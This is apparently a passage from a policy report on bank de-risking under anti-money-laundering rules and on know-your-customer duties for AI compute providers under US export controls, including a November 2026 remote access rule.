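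Cross-border payments grew as the number of correspondent banks fell, which suggests that banks were not shutting out large parts of the world. Rice and von Peter found that both the number and the value of payments rose between 2011 and 2018, and that the value rose even for most countries that lost correspondents. In 2020, despite the pandemic, the Bank for International Settlements recorded increases of 2 per cent in the number of payments and 7 per cent in their value. The FSB's *G20 Roadmap for Cross-border Payments* (2025), a progress report on an international effort to make such payments cheaper and faster, describes access to them as still broad at the global level.

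This is strong evidence against the most alarming accounts of de-risking. In the typical country, the remaining correspondents took over the business of those that left. But Rice and von Peter could not tell how much of the growth came from longer payment chains. When a direct link disappears, a payment may have to travel through a third country, and it then appears in the data as two cross-border messages instead of one.

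Harm to small groups is also hard to detect in global totals. Suppose the countries that banks most wanted to avoid accounted for 1 per cent of all payments and lost half of them. The world total would fall by half a per cent, and one year of growth at the 2020 rate would more than offset that loss. Total payments could therefore grow every year even if Somali remittance firms had no bank.

Collin and colleagues looked for harm in countries on FATF's lists of high-risk jurisdictions, where it should be most visible. FATF added more than fifty countries to these lists between 2010 and 2015, a step known as greylisting, which warns banks to be more careful with them. The researchers used SWIFT's monthly counts of customer payments for every country on the network from 2004 to mid-2014. They compared the change in a country's payments after it was listed with the change in unlisted countries,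 allowing for each country's existing trend.

Greylisted countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments, though the decline could take a year or more to appear. The number of payments they sent did not fall, and in some versions of the analysis rose slightly. Collin and colleagues found this puzzling, because a country that loses correspondent banks should have trouble both sending and receiving payments. Their result fits better with banks blocking or discouraging particular kinds of incoming payment, such as remittances or payments for exports.

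The study found little sign of wider damage. Exports from greylisted countries fell in some versions of the analysis but not in others, and the fall in remittances was too small to distinguish from chance. Foreign aid did not fall. A 10 per cent drop in the number of payments could also be less serious than it sounds if the missing ones were mostly small, but the data do not give amounts. There were also hints that payments to some countries were already growing unusually fast before the listing. That makes the later decline harder to interpret, so the study relied on the version of the analysis that allows for trends.

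This result differs from the finding that exporters in Turkey and Croatia lost half of their foreign sales partly because the two studies measure different things. Greylisting makes a country's banks more likely to lose a correspondent, but many will keep theirs, so the average effect on the country is bound to be smaller than the effect on a firm whose bank lost one. Other exporters in the same country may also pick up the lost orders. In addition, Collin and colleagues' data end in mid-2014, just as the wave of terminations that Borchert and colleagues studied was beginning.

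### Remittance prices and informal channels

Remittances became cheaper on the whole, even as countries lost correspondent banks. According to Rice and von Peter, costs fell in most countries that lost correspondents. Every country where costs rose had also lost correspondents, but so had virtually every other country, so this is weak evidence that the losses raised costs. Stronger evidence is that costs tended to fall less in countries that had lost more correspondents, and that the regions with the fewest, above all in Africa, had the highest costs. Those regions are also poorer and more remote, so some of the difference would exist anyway.

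Smets puts the average cost of sending $200 abroad at 6.5 per cent, or $13, in the first quarter of 2025. In South Asia, the cheapest region to send money to, it was 4.8 per cent. Domestic fast-payment systems typically charge well under 1 per cent. Smets attributes part of the gap to the decline in correspondent banking, which has left fewer banks to compete for a growing volume of payments. Another part arises because each bank in a chain screens the same payment for sanctions and money laundering. Longer chains therefore increase the cost of these checks even if no rule has changed.

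It is harder to establish where money goes when banks will not carry it, but some of it moves as cash. The Somali-American remittance companies turned to cash couriers after US banks closed their accounts, and about 42 per cent of the charities in the Charity & Security Network's survey reported carrying cash when they could not send money through banks. These reports come directly from people who moved the money, and they are worrying because cash carried by hand avoids the screening that banks apply to transfers.

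The statistical evidence is much weaker. Rice and von Peter note that most countries received more remittances in 2018 than in 2012 despite having fewer correspondent banks. They suggest that some of the money may have moved through less regulated channels, but it may equally have moved through the banks that remained. They also note that more $100 bills go to countries with a reputation for corruption, but people there have good reasons to want dollars in cash whether or not a correspondent bank has left.

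### How much of the retreat AML duties caused

Banks withdrew from many relationships, and some classes of customers were hit hard, but whether AML duties caused the withdrawals is more contested. Much of the evidence that they did comes from surveys of banks. In the World Bank's 2015 survey, according to Collin and colleagues, more than 60 per cent of large international banks cited the cost of checking customers as a reason for the decline in correspondent relationships. Borchert and colleagues asked 91 banks in 28 economies about correspondents that had left. Of the banks surveyed, 37 per cent said a main reason was that the business no longer justified the cost of additional checks, and 32 per cent named stricter AML enforcement. Only 3 per cent thought that falling demand from their own customers was important.

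Neither group's account is fully reliable, because a large bank would rather blame a regulator than admit it had lost interest in poor countries, and a respondent can often only guess why a correspondent left. Banks gave the FSB a more mixed account in 2017. Rice and von Peter report that about 40 per cent cited a change in business strategy, a third cited relationships that had become unprofitable because of the required checks or for other economic reasons, and 22 per cent cited compliance and reputation. AML duties were either a leading cause or one among several, depending on how one classifies the unprofitable relationships.

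Comparisons between countries are a better test of premise 1, which would fail if the same classes of customers lost their banks just as often where AML duties had not tightened. The findings on FATF's lists are evidence against that. Correspondent banks left repeatedly listed countries at a much higher rate, even after Rice and von Peter allowed for growth, trade and corruption, and payments to a country fell after FATF listed it. Collin and colleagues found that the two milder levels of listing had similar effects, although only the stricter of the two led to active calls for enhanced due diligence. This suggests that banks reacted to the listing itself, because if they had only been checking more closely and catching more bad payments, one would expect the stricter level to have a clearly larger effect.

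Some of the lost business may have been illicit. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Lee, Fracassi and Roukny) uses the staggered timing of FATF's country evaluations to estimate the effects of stronger AML policies. Trade between two countries fell by 4 per cent, mainly in categories of goods that lend themselves to money laundering, while foreign direct investment rose by 8 per cent and detected money-laundering cases rose by 37 per cent. At least part of the lost trade was therefore probably fraudulent invoicing, and losing it did not exclude legitimate customers.

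If pressure from regulators drives the retreat, it should be strongest where regulators are strict, but the evidence conflicts. In *Clean Money, High Costs?*, a Federal Reserve discussion paper, Stebunovs (2025) found that money-laundering risk raises the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement, which is consistent with premise 1. But Collin and colleagues found no decline in payments to greylisted countries from the United States, or from FATF's members as a group. The decline came mostly from countries with weak AML institutions, although payments also fell from countries whose banks had branches in the United States and so answered to American regulators. Collin and colleagues suggest that banks in weakly supervised countries may lack the means to check customers cheaply, and so avoid the risky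 ones. If so, the banks quickest to refuse customers are those least able to check them, and a strict regulator at home is not the only reason banks refuse.

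## Why a duty to screen leads firms to refuse customers

A bank may refuse a customer because checking it costs too much, or because a mistake would bring a penalty. Both reasons fit into one calculation. Let *r* be the margin that the bank earns on the customer in a year, after ordinary running costs but before any AML checks. Let *c* be the yearly cost of those checks, *p* the chance that serving the customer leads to a violation that the authorities punish, and *L* the bank's loss if that happens. A bank that cares only about expected profit keeps the customer if

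*r* − *c* − *pL* > 0.

The sum only has to be above zero because refusing a customer earns the bank nothing and costs it nothing. More thorough checks raise *c* but lower *p*, so a sensible bank chooses the depth of checking that minimizes *c* + *pL*, and refuses the customer if even that minimum exceeds *r*. Premise 2 holds if the customers that banks dropped would have been profitable without *c* and *pL*, and fails if *r* was already below zero.

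### Small customers

The bank made $2,000 before checks on the corner shop that sends money abroad, and enhanced due diligence cost $5,000. The bank would lose $3,000 on the shop even if *p* were zero, so it closes the account however honest the shop is. A company with a hundred such shops might bring in $200,000 and cost only $20,000 to check, because the bank reads one set of ownership papers instead of a hundred. As a customer's business grows, the cost of checking it rises much more slowly than the margin.

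Checks on ordinary customers are cheap. Banks studied by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, spent an average of $15 per new account on customer due diligence, with a range from $5 to $44 (ABA Banking Journal, 2020). But for money transmitters, such as remittance firms, that serve high-risk countries, the Treasury's 2023 strategy found that the cost of checks and monitoring "often outweighs the revenue generated by these accounts" (quoted in Vixio's *High AML/CFT compliance costs and risks are most important causes of de-risking*).

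GAO estimated that 11 banks each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018, and that these costs tended to be proportionally greater for the smaller banks. A small bank may therefore refuse a customer that a large bank could screen and still serve at a profit.

British evidence fits this part of the formula. In *Drivers & Impacts of Derisking* (2016), a study for the Financial Conduct Authority, Artingstall, Dove and colleagues found that banks were in many cases more likely to drop small and medium-sized firms than larger firms in the same sector, according to the Association of Corporate Treasurers. If the sector's reputation alone had driven the decisions, size should have made little difference. (Small firms may also have weaker controls against crime, which would raise *p*.)

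### Customers who are hard to verify

A larger customer can bring in more than its checks cost and still be unprofitable because of the risk of a violation. Suppose a trading company with owners in three countries would earn the bank $20,000 a year, and routine checks cost $4,000. On paper the company looks like 999 other applicants, and the bank expects five of the 1,000 to lead to a punished violation, so the probability *p* is 0.5 per cent. If the loss from a punished violation, *L*, is $5 million, the expected loss *pL* is $25,000. After subtracting this and the cost of checks from its earnings, the bank expects to lose $9,000 on the company.

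That average combines two kinds of company. Say 950 of the applicants are honest, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of bringing a penalty, perhaps because one of its own customers turns out to be a criminal. The other 50 are fronts, and each has an 8.1 per cent chance. An honest company would then cost the bank only $5,000 in expected penalties and leave a profit of $11,000. But the bank cannot tell the two kinds apart, so it applies the average to every applicant.

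If deeper checks could separate the two groups perfectly, the bank could accept the 950 and turn away the 50. It would profit from doing so as long as the extra checks cost less than $10,250 per applicant. If they cost more, the bank does better to refuse all 1,000. This can happen even if nobody at the bank dislikes foreigners, as long as honest applicants have no cheap way to prove that they are honest.

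### Vague standards

A bank cannot be sure how much checking a regulator will later consider enough. This uncertainty raises *c*, because the bank does extra checks in case an examiner expects them. It also raises *p*, because the bank may be penalized for a decision that seemed reasonable at the time.

For example, a bank might have a customer with a margin of $12,000 and face an *L* of $5 million. Under a clear standard, checks cost $4,000 and *p* is 0.1 per cent, so the bank expects to earn $3,000. Under a vague standard, checks cost $6,000 and *p* rises to 0.15 per cent, so the bank expects to lose $1,500, even though the customer and the penalty are the same.

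Bankers gave the Treasury much the same explanation. *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023), a commentary by lawyers at Ballard Spahr in Consumer Finance Monitor, quotes the Treasury strategy's account of its interviews. Banks said they had too little guidance on what a risk-based approach means, so they "err on the side of caution". They also complained that examiners judged AML programmes inconsistently. The lawyers add that such a vague standard makes it easy to decide, after a violation comes to light, that the bank's policy was not risk-based enough.

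### The size of the penalty

American penalties for AML failures were once small by the standards of a large bank. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) lists fines of $24 million for Arab Bank, $25 million for Riggs Bank and $50 million for AmSouth Bank, all for failing to report suspicious activity.

Penalties then grew much larger. In December 2012 HSBC agreed to pay US authorities about $1.9 billion. It admitted to serious failures in its anti-money-laundering controls, which had let Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through the bank. In June 2014 BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to violating US sanctions and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. It also lost the right to clear some kinds of dollar payments through New York for a year.

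With losses this large, even tiny probabilities matter. If serving the corner shop added a one-in-a-million chance of a penalty like HSBC's, *pL* would be about $1,900, nearly all of the shop's margin before checks.

That arithmetic probably overstates the danger, though. Both banks paid penalties for misconduct that had gone on for years and involved enormous sums, and BNP Paribas had deliberately hidden the names of sanctioned clients. The two cases show how much a bank could lose, but carelessly checking one shop would not have led to a penalty of this kind. Compliance staff may not make that distinction when they assess a small customer.

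The staff who decide whether to accept a customer also have their own incentives. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) reports that everyone in a compliance department can lose their jobs after a major scandal, while bankers who bring in business earn bonuses and promotion. One senior banker interviewed for the study said that the standard response to a lapse was to "reach out and throttle an underling". A compliance officer therefore personally bears part of *L* but receives little or none of *r*.

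### No penalty for a wrongful refusal

A bank that serves a money launderer risks *L*. If it turns away an honest customer, it loses only the profit it would have made, which is close to nothing for a small customer. The customer may lose far more, as the exporters in Turkey and Croatia did when banks further up the chain withdrew, but the bank does not count that loss when it decides.

Even if the trading company would lose $100,000 in profit without an account, the bank compares only its own expected loss of $9,000 from serving the company with the zero it loses by refusing, so it refuses. It would accept the company if it had to pay, say, $10,000 for each honest applicant it rejected. With 950 honest applicants in 1,000, refusing would then cost an average of $9,500 per applicant, slightly more than serving them. AML law imposes no such charge. Customers can occasionally use other laws,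 as Dahabshiil did when it brought a competition claim against Barclays, but a corner shop is unlikely to go to court over an account worth $2,000 a year to its bank.

Reporting has the same imbalance: Consumer Finance Monitor notes that no one has faced an enforcement action for filing too many suspicious activity reports.

### Refusals passed down a chain

A bank may refuse a customer because another bank objects, even if its own regulator would let it serve that customer. Small banks depend on correspondent banks for access to dollars. If a correspondent decides that remittance firms are too risky, it can tell the banks it serves not to send those firms' payments through it, or stop serving a bank that sends too many.

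Suppose a small bank earns $2 million a year from business that needs dollar payments, which it makes through a larger correspondent bank. It also earns $1,000 a year from a remittance shop, after the cost of checks. If keeping the shop raises the chance of losing the correspondent by just 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss is $2,000, which is more than the shop brings in, so the bank closes the account. Here *L* is the loss of a supplier rather than a fine. The small bank may have checked the shop thoroughly, but the correspondent sees only that the bank serves remittance firms and judges the bank on that basis.

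Correspondent banks ask the banks they serve which categories of customer they restrict or prohibit. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, includes this question in its standard questionnaire for correspondent relationships, with money services businesses and charities among the examples. The question does not oblige a bank to refuse these customers, and it is hard to establish how often correspondents insist on refusal because their agreements with other banks are private. The number of links between banks has fallen, though, which shows that correspondents' threat to end relationships was real.

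### Takáts's model of "crying wolf"

High penalties can also lead banks to report too much. Takáts (2011) argues in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* that more reports can then convey less information, just as villagers learn nothing from a boy who cries wolf every day.

The model has one bank, one government and one transaction, which may be money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction, which gives it a high or low signal that is usually right but never certain. It then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and chooses how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an honest transaction.

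Consider a bank that has seen a low signal. It would like to stay silent, but a small chance of laundering remains. It reports anyway if

(chance of laundering after a low signal) × (chance that the government uncovers it) × fine > cost of a report.

For example, suppose 1 per cent of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90 per cent of the time. After a low signal, the chance of laundering is about 0.11 per cent. If the government uncovers a tenth of unreported laundering and a report costs $100, the bank reports every transaction once the fine exceeds about $892,000. The government then learns nothing from the reports about which transactions to investigate.

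Takáts concludes that prosecutions first rise and then fall as fines increase. If fines are very low, the bank does not bother to monitor. Very high fines are worse for society than none, because the bank pays for monitoring and reports that help nobody. Takáts also concludes that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. A bank responds to the chance of discovery multiplied by the fine, which is the same product as *pL*. The government will investigate harder anyway when laundering is more harmful, which raises the chance of discovery, so a lower fine can have the same effect.

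Takáts's American figures fit the model. Reports from banks and other deposit-takers rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, as fines increased. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and had not recovered by 2003. But a few years of national totals cannot rule out other explanations, and some later evidence does not fit the model. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used detailed Italian data and found that banks reported more because of inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. More pressure on banks can therefore produce useful information, at least up to a point.

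The bank in Takáts's model must serve every customer, so any conclusion about refusals is an inference. Suppose the bank could also decline a transaction. If the fine is $90,000, staying silent after a low signal costs the bank about $10 in expected fines, so a transfer that earns $15 is worth making. If the fine is $900,000, the cheapest way to make that transfer is to file a $100 report, so the bank would decline it. The bank would still make a transfer that earns $500, but it would file a pointless report on the client. High fines would thus lead banks to over-report their lucrative customers and refuse their small ones.

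Takáts recommends a fee on each report to discourage needless filing. If banks can refuse customers, such a fee would make small customers even less attractive. Lower fines, which Takáts also recommends, do not have this drawback.

### Experiments on firms and banks

If firms weigh risk against reward as the formula implies, they should be more likely to refuse customers who are riskier or less lucrative. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested both predictions by writing to thousands of firms.

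Their first experiment concerned companies that set up other companies for clients, including shell companies. Zimmerman, in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, summarises it. The researchers posed as 21 fictitious people and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 180 countries, asking each to set up a company anonymously. They varied the details at random. The low-risk customer came from a rich country with little corruption. The "corruption" customer came from a very corrupt country and worked in government procurement. The "terrorism" customer was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia. In another version, the customer offered to pay a premium for confidentiality. Outside the United States, the firms responded as follows:

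| Customer | No reply | Refused | Willing to set up the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 44.9% | 11.1% | 44.0% |
| Corruption | 53.6% | 8.4% | 38.0% |
| Terrorism | 58.1% | 10.1% | 31.8% |
| Premium offered | 49.9% | 12.3% | 37.8% |

Firms did not refuse riskier customers outright more often, but they more often failed to reply, which has much the same effect on an applicant. The share of firms willing to help fell by more than a quarter for the terrorism customer, a real but modest drop for such an alarming profile. Offering more money did not make firms more willing, perhaps because an offer to pay extra for secrecy looks suspicious, so that *p* rose along with *r*.

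In a related study, *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) sent 2,161 requests to 1,639 such firms. Some requests mentioned international standards or possible legal penalties. These reminders had little effect across the whole sample, although firms in tax havens responded markedly. One explanation is that firms elsewhere thought punishment so unlikely (*p* almost zero) that a reminder of *L* made little difference.

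Banks have more to fear from regulators, and to test them Findley and colleagues used real companies instead of invented people. They incorporated a dozen around the world and asked about 5,000 banks for accounts, writing to each three times. Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk locations, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh signalled corruption, and Pakistan signalled terrorist finance. Some emails added that the owner insisted on secrecy. The stated turnover was more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. Findley and colleagues asked 116 scholars to predict the results, and most expected banks to be highly sensitive to risk.

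Banks replied to only 22.7 per cent of the 15,563 emails, about the rate at which they had answered a harmless test message. They ignored and refused Pakistani entities and demands for secrecy more often. But most other differences in risk had little effect beyond the rate of reply, and turnover made no significant difference. The published summary, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), says that banks distinguished only marginally between risky and safe customers, if at all. *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman) more mildly describes banks as "moderately responsive to risk", but with small effects.

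These results fit the formula poorly, because a sixtyfold difference in turnover should have mattered to a bank that weighs reward. Part of the explanation may be that turnover is a poor guide to margin, and that a bank has little reason to believe a figure in an email from an unknown foreign company. The experiment also recorded only replies to a first enquiry, and a bank that replies encouragingly can still refuse the customer after seeing the documents.

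Findley and colleagues prefer another explanation, that banks follow "organizational scripts", routines that staff apply to everyone without weighing each case. This partly fits the formula, because a compliance department may do the calculation once for a whole class of customers and write the answer into a manual. That would explain why branch staff ignore an applicant's turnover. But Findley and colleagues believe many routines grow out of habit and may serve no purpose. If so, banks could go on refusing a class of customers long after serving them had become profitable.

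One finding supports premise 2 more directly. When a request looked dangerous enough to change a bank's response, the bank tended to reject it rather than ask for more evidence. Findley and colleagues describe this as a binary choice to accept or reject, although the risk-based approach calls for closer checks. Banks would behave this way if they found refusing cheaper than checking. However, all the applicants were unfamiliar companies writing from abroad, so the experiment provides little evidence about how banks treat a remittance firm or charity they have served for years.

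### Profitability or regulation

The Treasury's 2023 strategy named profitability, which depends partly on the cost of AML compliance, as the main cause of de-risking. According to Rosenberg, the strategy also considered reputational risk, risk appetite, unclear expectations and regulatory burdens. It said the government had limited authority over some of these causes, particularly banks' business decisions.

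Davis Polk complained that the Treasury's explanation played down the government's role, and argued that for many banks the rules and the extra attention from supervisors make these accounts unviable. Consumer Finance Monitor called the explanation "arguably circular".

The Treasury and Davis Polk are partly describing the same thing. The Treasury is right that banks drop customers whose expected profit, *r* − *c* − *pL*, is negative. Davis Polk is referring to *c* and *pL*, the terms that depend on AML rules and their enforcement. The bank closes the corner shop's account because it is unprofitable, and it is unprofitable because the AML check costs $5,000.

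The Treasury and Davis Polk do disagree about responsibility, and Davis Polk has the stronger argument. A government has little control over *r*, but it decides what checks to require, how clearly to explain them and how heavily to punish mistakes, so it has considerable influence over these "business decisions". The Treasury can fairly answer that some of the cost is unavoidable, because remittance firms and charities do get used by criminals, and a rule that cost banks nothing would probably stop very few criminals.

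A shop that brought in only $800 would have lost its account even without AML duties, but surveys suggest that those duties led to many real closures. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) reports that 40 of 86 banks with money transmitters as customers closed at least one such account between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering. Banks commonly said that the customer had not supplied the information they needed or that compliance costs had made the account unprofitable, and they also mentioned the attention these customers drew from regulators. In an earlier GAO survey of banks near the Mexican border, about 80 per cent (plus or minus 11 points) limited or did not offer accounts to high-risk customers because of that attention (described in regreport.info, 2018).

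These are again the banks' own explanations, and they do not show whether *c* or *pL* mattered more. The choice of remedy depends on which did. Making routine checks free would save the corner shop's account but not the trading company's. The trading company needs either a cheap way to prove that it is honest or a smaller expected penalty for the bank that serves it.

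## What compute providers are required to check

"KYC for compute" can mean at least five duties. A provider may have to identify a customer by confirming that the company exists and that whoever opens the account acts for it. It may have to verify ownership by tracing the people or parent company in control. It may also have to report certain customers or uses to a government, refuse certain customers, or get a licence before serving them.

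For a small startup the differences matter a great deal. Tracing owners takes much longer than an identity check. A provider that reports a customer can usually go on serving it. Only a mandatory refusal, or a licence that the government denies, legally keeps the customer from the chips. The main American schemes combine these duties in different ways:

| Scheme | Status | Who must act | Duties | Size at which they begin |
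|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme (2023) | Researchers' proposal | Compute providers | Identify, verify ownership, report high-risk customers, refuse those the government names | Computation needed to train a model like GPT-4 |
| Commerce Department's IaaS rule (2024) | Proposed, apparently never adopted | US cloud companies and, through them, foreign resellers | Identify foreign customers and their owners, report large training runs, refuse on the department's order | None for identity checks; very large models for reports |
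| Chip-export policy for China (January 2026) | Final rule | US exporters and the Chinese companies that receive the chips | Exporter obtains a licence; recipient screens remote users and refuses prohibited ones | None |
| Remote access rule (November 2026) | In force, open to comment | Chip exporters and overseas data centres | Verify ownership, obtain a licence | 12,000,000 TPP for companies from listed countries |

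### Egan and Heim's proposal

When Egan and Heim published their proposal in October 2023, US cloud companies had no obligation to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced chips. They proposed a threshold based on the total number of operations a customer performs, so a customer that uses 100 chips for ten months counts the same as one that uses 1,000 chips for one month. They wanted the government to reassess the threshold regularly with industry, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Providers would also have to cooperate, since a customer could otherwise stay under the threshold by splitting its work among several clouds.

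Above the threshold, a provider would identify the customer, verify its owners, keep records and report anyone who matched the government's high-risk profile. The government could then require the provider to deny access to "entities of concern". A provider would not have to decide whether a suspicious customer was dangerous. Egan and Heim also suggested new export rules to restrict the supply of large amounts of compute to companies on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

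They advised against a blanket ban on Chinese use of American clouds, arguing that a handful of advanced chips would give a Chinese company no advantage over what China can already do. A ban would also take business from American providers and encourage China to rely on its own chips or find access elsewhere.

The scheme covers computing used to develop models but not to run finished ones. A startup that rents chips only to serve an existing model to its users would fall outside it, whatever its size.

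### The 2024 proposal for cloud customers

Three months later, the Commerce Department proposed a much broader duty to identify customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have applied to any American company that offers IaaS, including resellers. It implemented a January 2021 presidential order on foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones, and an October 2023 order on AI.

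The proposal would have required each provider to run a "customer identification program" to verify foreign customers and their beneficial owners, both when they opened an account and while they kept it. It set no minimum amount of computing, so it would have covered a foreign student renting one cheap server, though the department said its standards took account of a provider's size, complexity and risk. American customers were exempt from verification, but a provider could hardly tell which customers were foreign without asking all of them for some information.

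Providers would also have had to make sure their foreign resellers checked customers in the same way. If a company in Vietnam leased servers from an American cloud provider and rented them to local developers, the American provider would have been responsible for the Vietnamese company's checks.

The reporting duty was much narrower. A provider would have to tell the department when it knew that a foreign person was using its service to train a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The report would name the person and confirm the training run. Foreign resellers would send the same information to the American provider, which would pass it on. The department was to set the technical criteria for such models, and the 2023 order used 10^26 operations as a provisional threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that threshold.

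The proposal required providers to refuse customers only under what it called special measures. After an investigation, the Secretary of Commerce could prohibit or set conditions on accounts for a particular foreign person with a pattern of malicious use. The Secretary could do the same for everyone in a foreign jurisdiction where a significant number of people used or resold American cloud services for malicious purposes. A measure against a jurisdiction could shut out every honest startup there, but the cloud companies would be following a government order rather than de-risking.

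A provider could get an exemption from the identity checks if it convinced the department that it followed good security practices to deter abuse. It could seek the exemption for itself, for one type of account or customer, or for a foreign reseller.

The proposal seems never to have become a final rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the October 2023 order, which had called for the training reports and the checks by foreign resellers. He did not revoke the 2021 order, which he had signed at the end of his first term. The remote access rule does not revive the proposal, because it amends the export regulations and the identity checks belonged to a separate part of the Commerce Department's rules. An American company that rents out chips in American data centres therefore appears to have no general duty to identify its customers, although sanctions law forbids it to serve certain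 people.

### Export rules before November 2026

Export controls instead regulate where chips go. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. This applies even when the company takes delivery elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still covers these companies' subsidiaries abroad.

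Companies had become unsure about this because of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and exporters could not tell which older requirements still applied.

The guidance that BIS published alongside the May 2025 announcement was the closest thing to a screening duty for rented compute at the time. BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence to sell chips to a cloud company if the supplier knew that the company would use them to train AI models for customers headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS also listed signs that a buyer might be diverting chips, such as being unable to show that its data centre had enough power and cooling, and encouraged suppliers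 to check who owned new customers. The guidance explained how existing law might apply and created no general duty to screen tenants. It was also hard to apply, since a provider rarely knows what a customer's model is for.

In January 2026 BIS added a KYC duty to the export rules, but it applied to companies in China and Macau. BIS also began to review applications to sell China certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would deny them, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The law firm Pillsbury says the policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second that are also on sale in the United States.

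The terms in the Federal Register (2026) require the final recipient to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the recipient may well be a cloud company or data centre that rents out the chips, in which case it must check its own customers against US lists and for ties to foreign militaries. The American exporter has to confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale.

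This condition is stricter than Egan and Heim's scheme in one way. It has no threshold, so a prohibited user counts even if it rents a single chip. But an ordinary Chinese startup can still rent. A startup in Europe or America would encounter the condition only if it rented from one of these recipients in China or Macau.

### How the remote access rule works

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires data-centre operators outside the United States, and not only those in China and Macau, to look closely at who their tenants are. BIS issued it, but the Treasury, which also enforces customer checks in banks, wrote it together with the National Security Council. (The text writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where most people write AI.)

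The new rule controls remote access to compute indirectly, by restricting the movement of chips according to who will rent them. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The rule narrows that position without quite abandoning it. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, or to move them between or within foreign countries, if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide significant compute to companies from D:5 countries or Macau.

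The Remote Access Security Act would bring remote access itself under export-control law. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl, but it has not become law. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, still listed it as forthcoming legislation on 4 December. They also point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Chips that never leave the country are not exports, so the remote access rule does not cover them.

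#### Knowledge

In export law, a supplier can have "knowledge" of something without being certain of it. Awareness of a high probability is enough, and officials can infer that awareness if the supplier consciously disregarded the facts or avoided learning them.

Suppose a server maker sells 2,000 chips to a data centre in Norway. If the operator has announced a Chinese internet company as its main tenant, the server maker clearly has knowledge of a Chinese tenant. It has no such knowledge if the operator plausibly names Norwegian banks as tenants and nothing suggests otherwise. But if it notices hints of a Chinese tenant and decides not to ask, it may be treated as if it knew. The standard therefore gives suppliers a strong reason to ask questions, although the licence requirement formally depends on what they know.

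#### Headquarters and owners

A tenant counts towards the restriction if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. A games studio in Dublin counts if it belongs to a Singapore holding company owned by a company in Shenzhen, because its ultimate parent is Chinese. A Dublin studio with no parent company does not count, even if its founders are Chinese citizens living in the city.

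The checks the rule requires are broader than the test itself. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters and data centres must carry out "robust due diligence" and find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns part of a customer or controls it, even through other companies. Suppose a fund in Shanghai owns 10 per cent of a startup in Berlin. The fund is not the startup's parent, so its stake does not trigger a licence requirement, but the data centre's checks should find it. FinCEN's definition of a beneficial owner gives banks an ownership threshold of 25 per cent, but the summary of the remote access rule gives no minimum share.

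The rule also covers "direct or indirect access". If a data centre leases chips to a neocloud, which leases them to a reseller, which rents them to a company in Beijing, that company has indirect access. An operator that checks only its immediate customer could miss the company in Beijing.

#### Licences and deadlines

The exporter needs the licence if it knows about the tenants when it sells the chips. If the data centre takes on such tenants later, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs the licence instead. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. A data centre that bought its chips lawfully in 2025 can therefore come under the rule in 2027 if it signs such a tenant.

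Foreign-made equipment is usually exempt from US export rules if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster reports that operators cannot rely on this exemption for advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, or related software and technology.

Data centres that already provided significant compute to such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, if they want to continue. Just applying by then may not be enough. Without a licence, they may "face future export restrictions", which could make it harder to buy their next generation of chips. The public comment period ends on 19 January, which leaves BIS four weeks to answer objections before the deadline. Some shipments already on their way when the rule appeared have a separate 30-day grace period.

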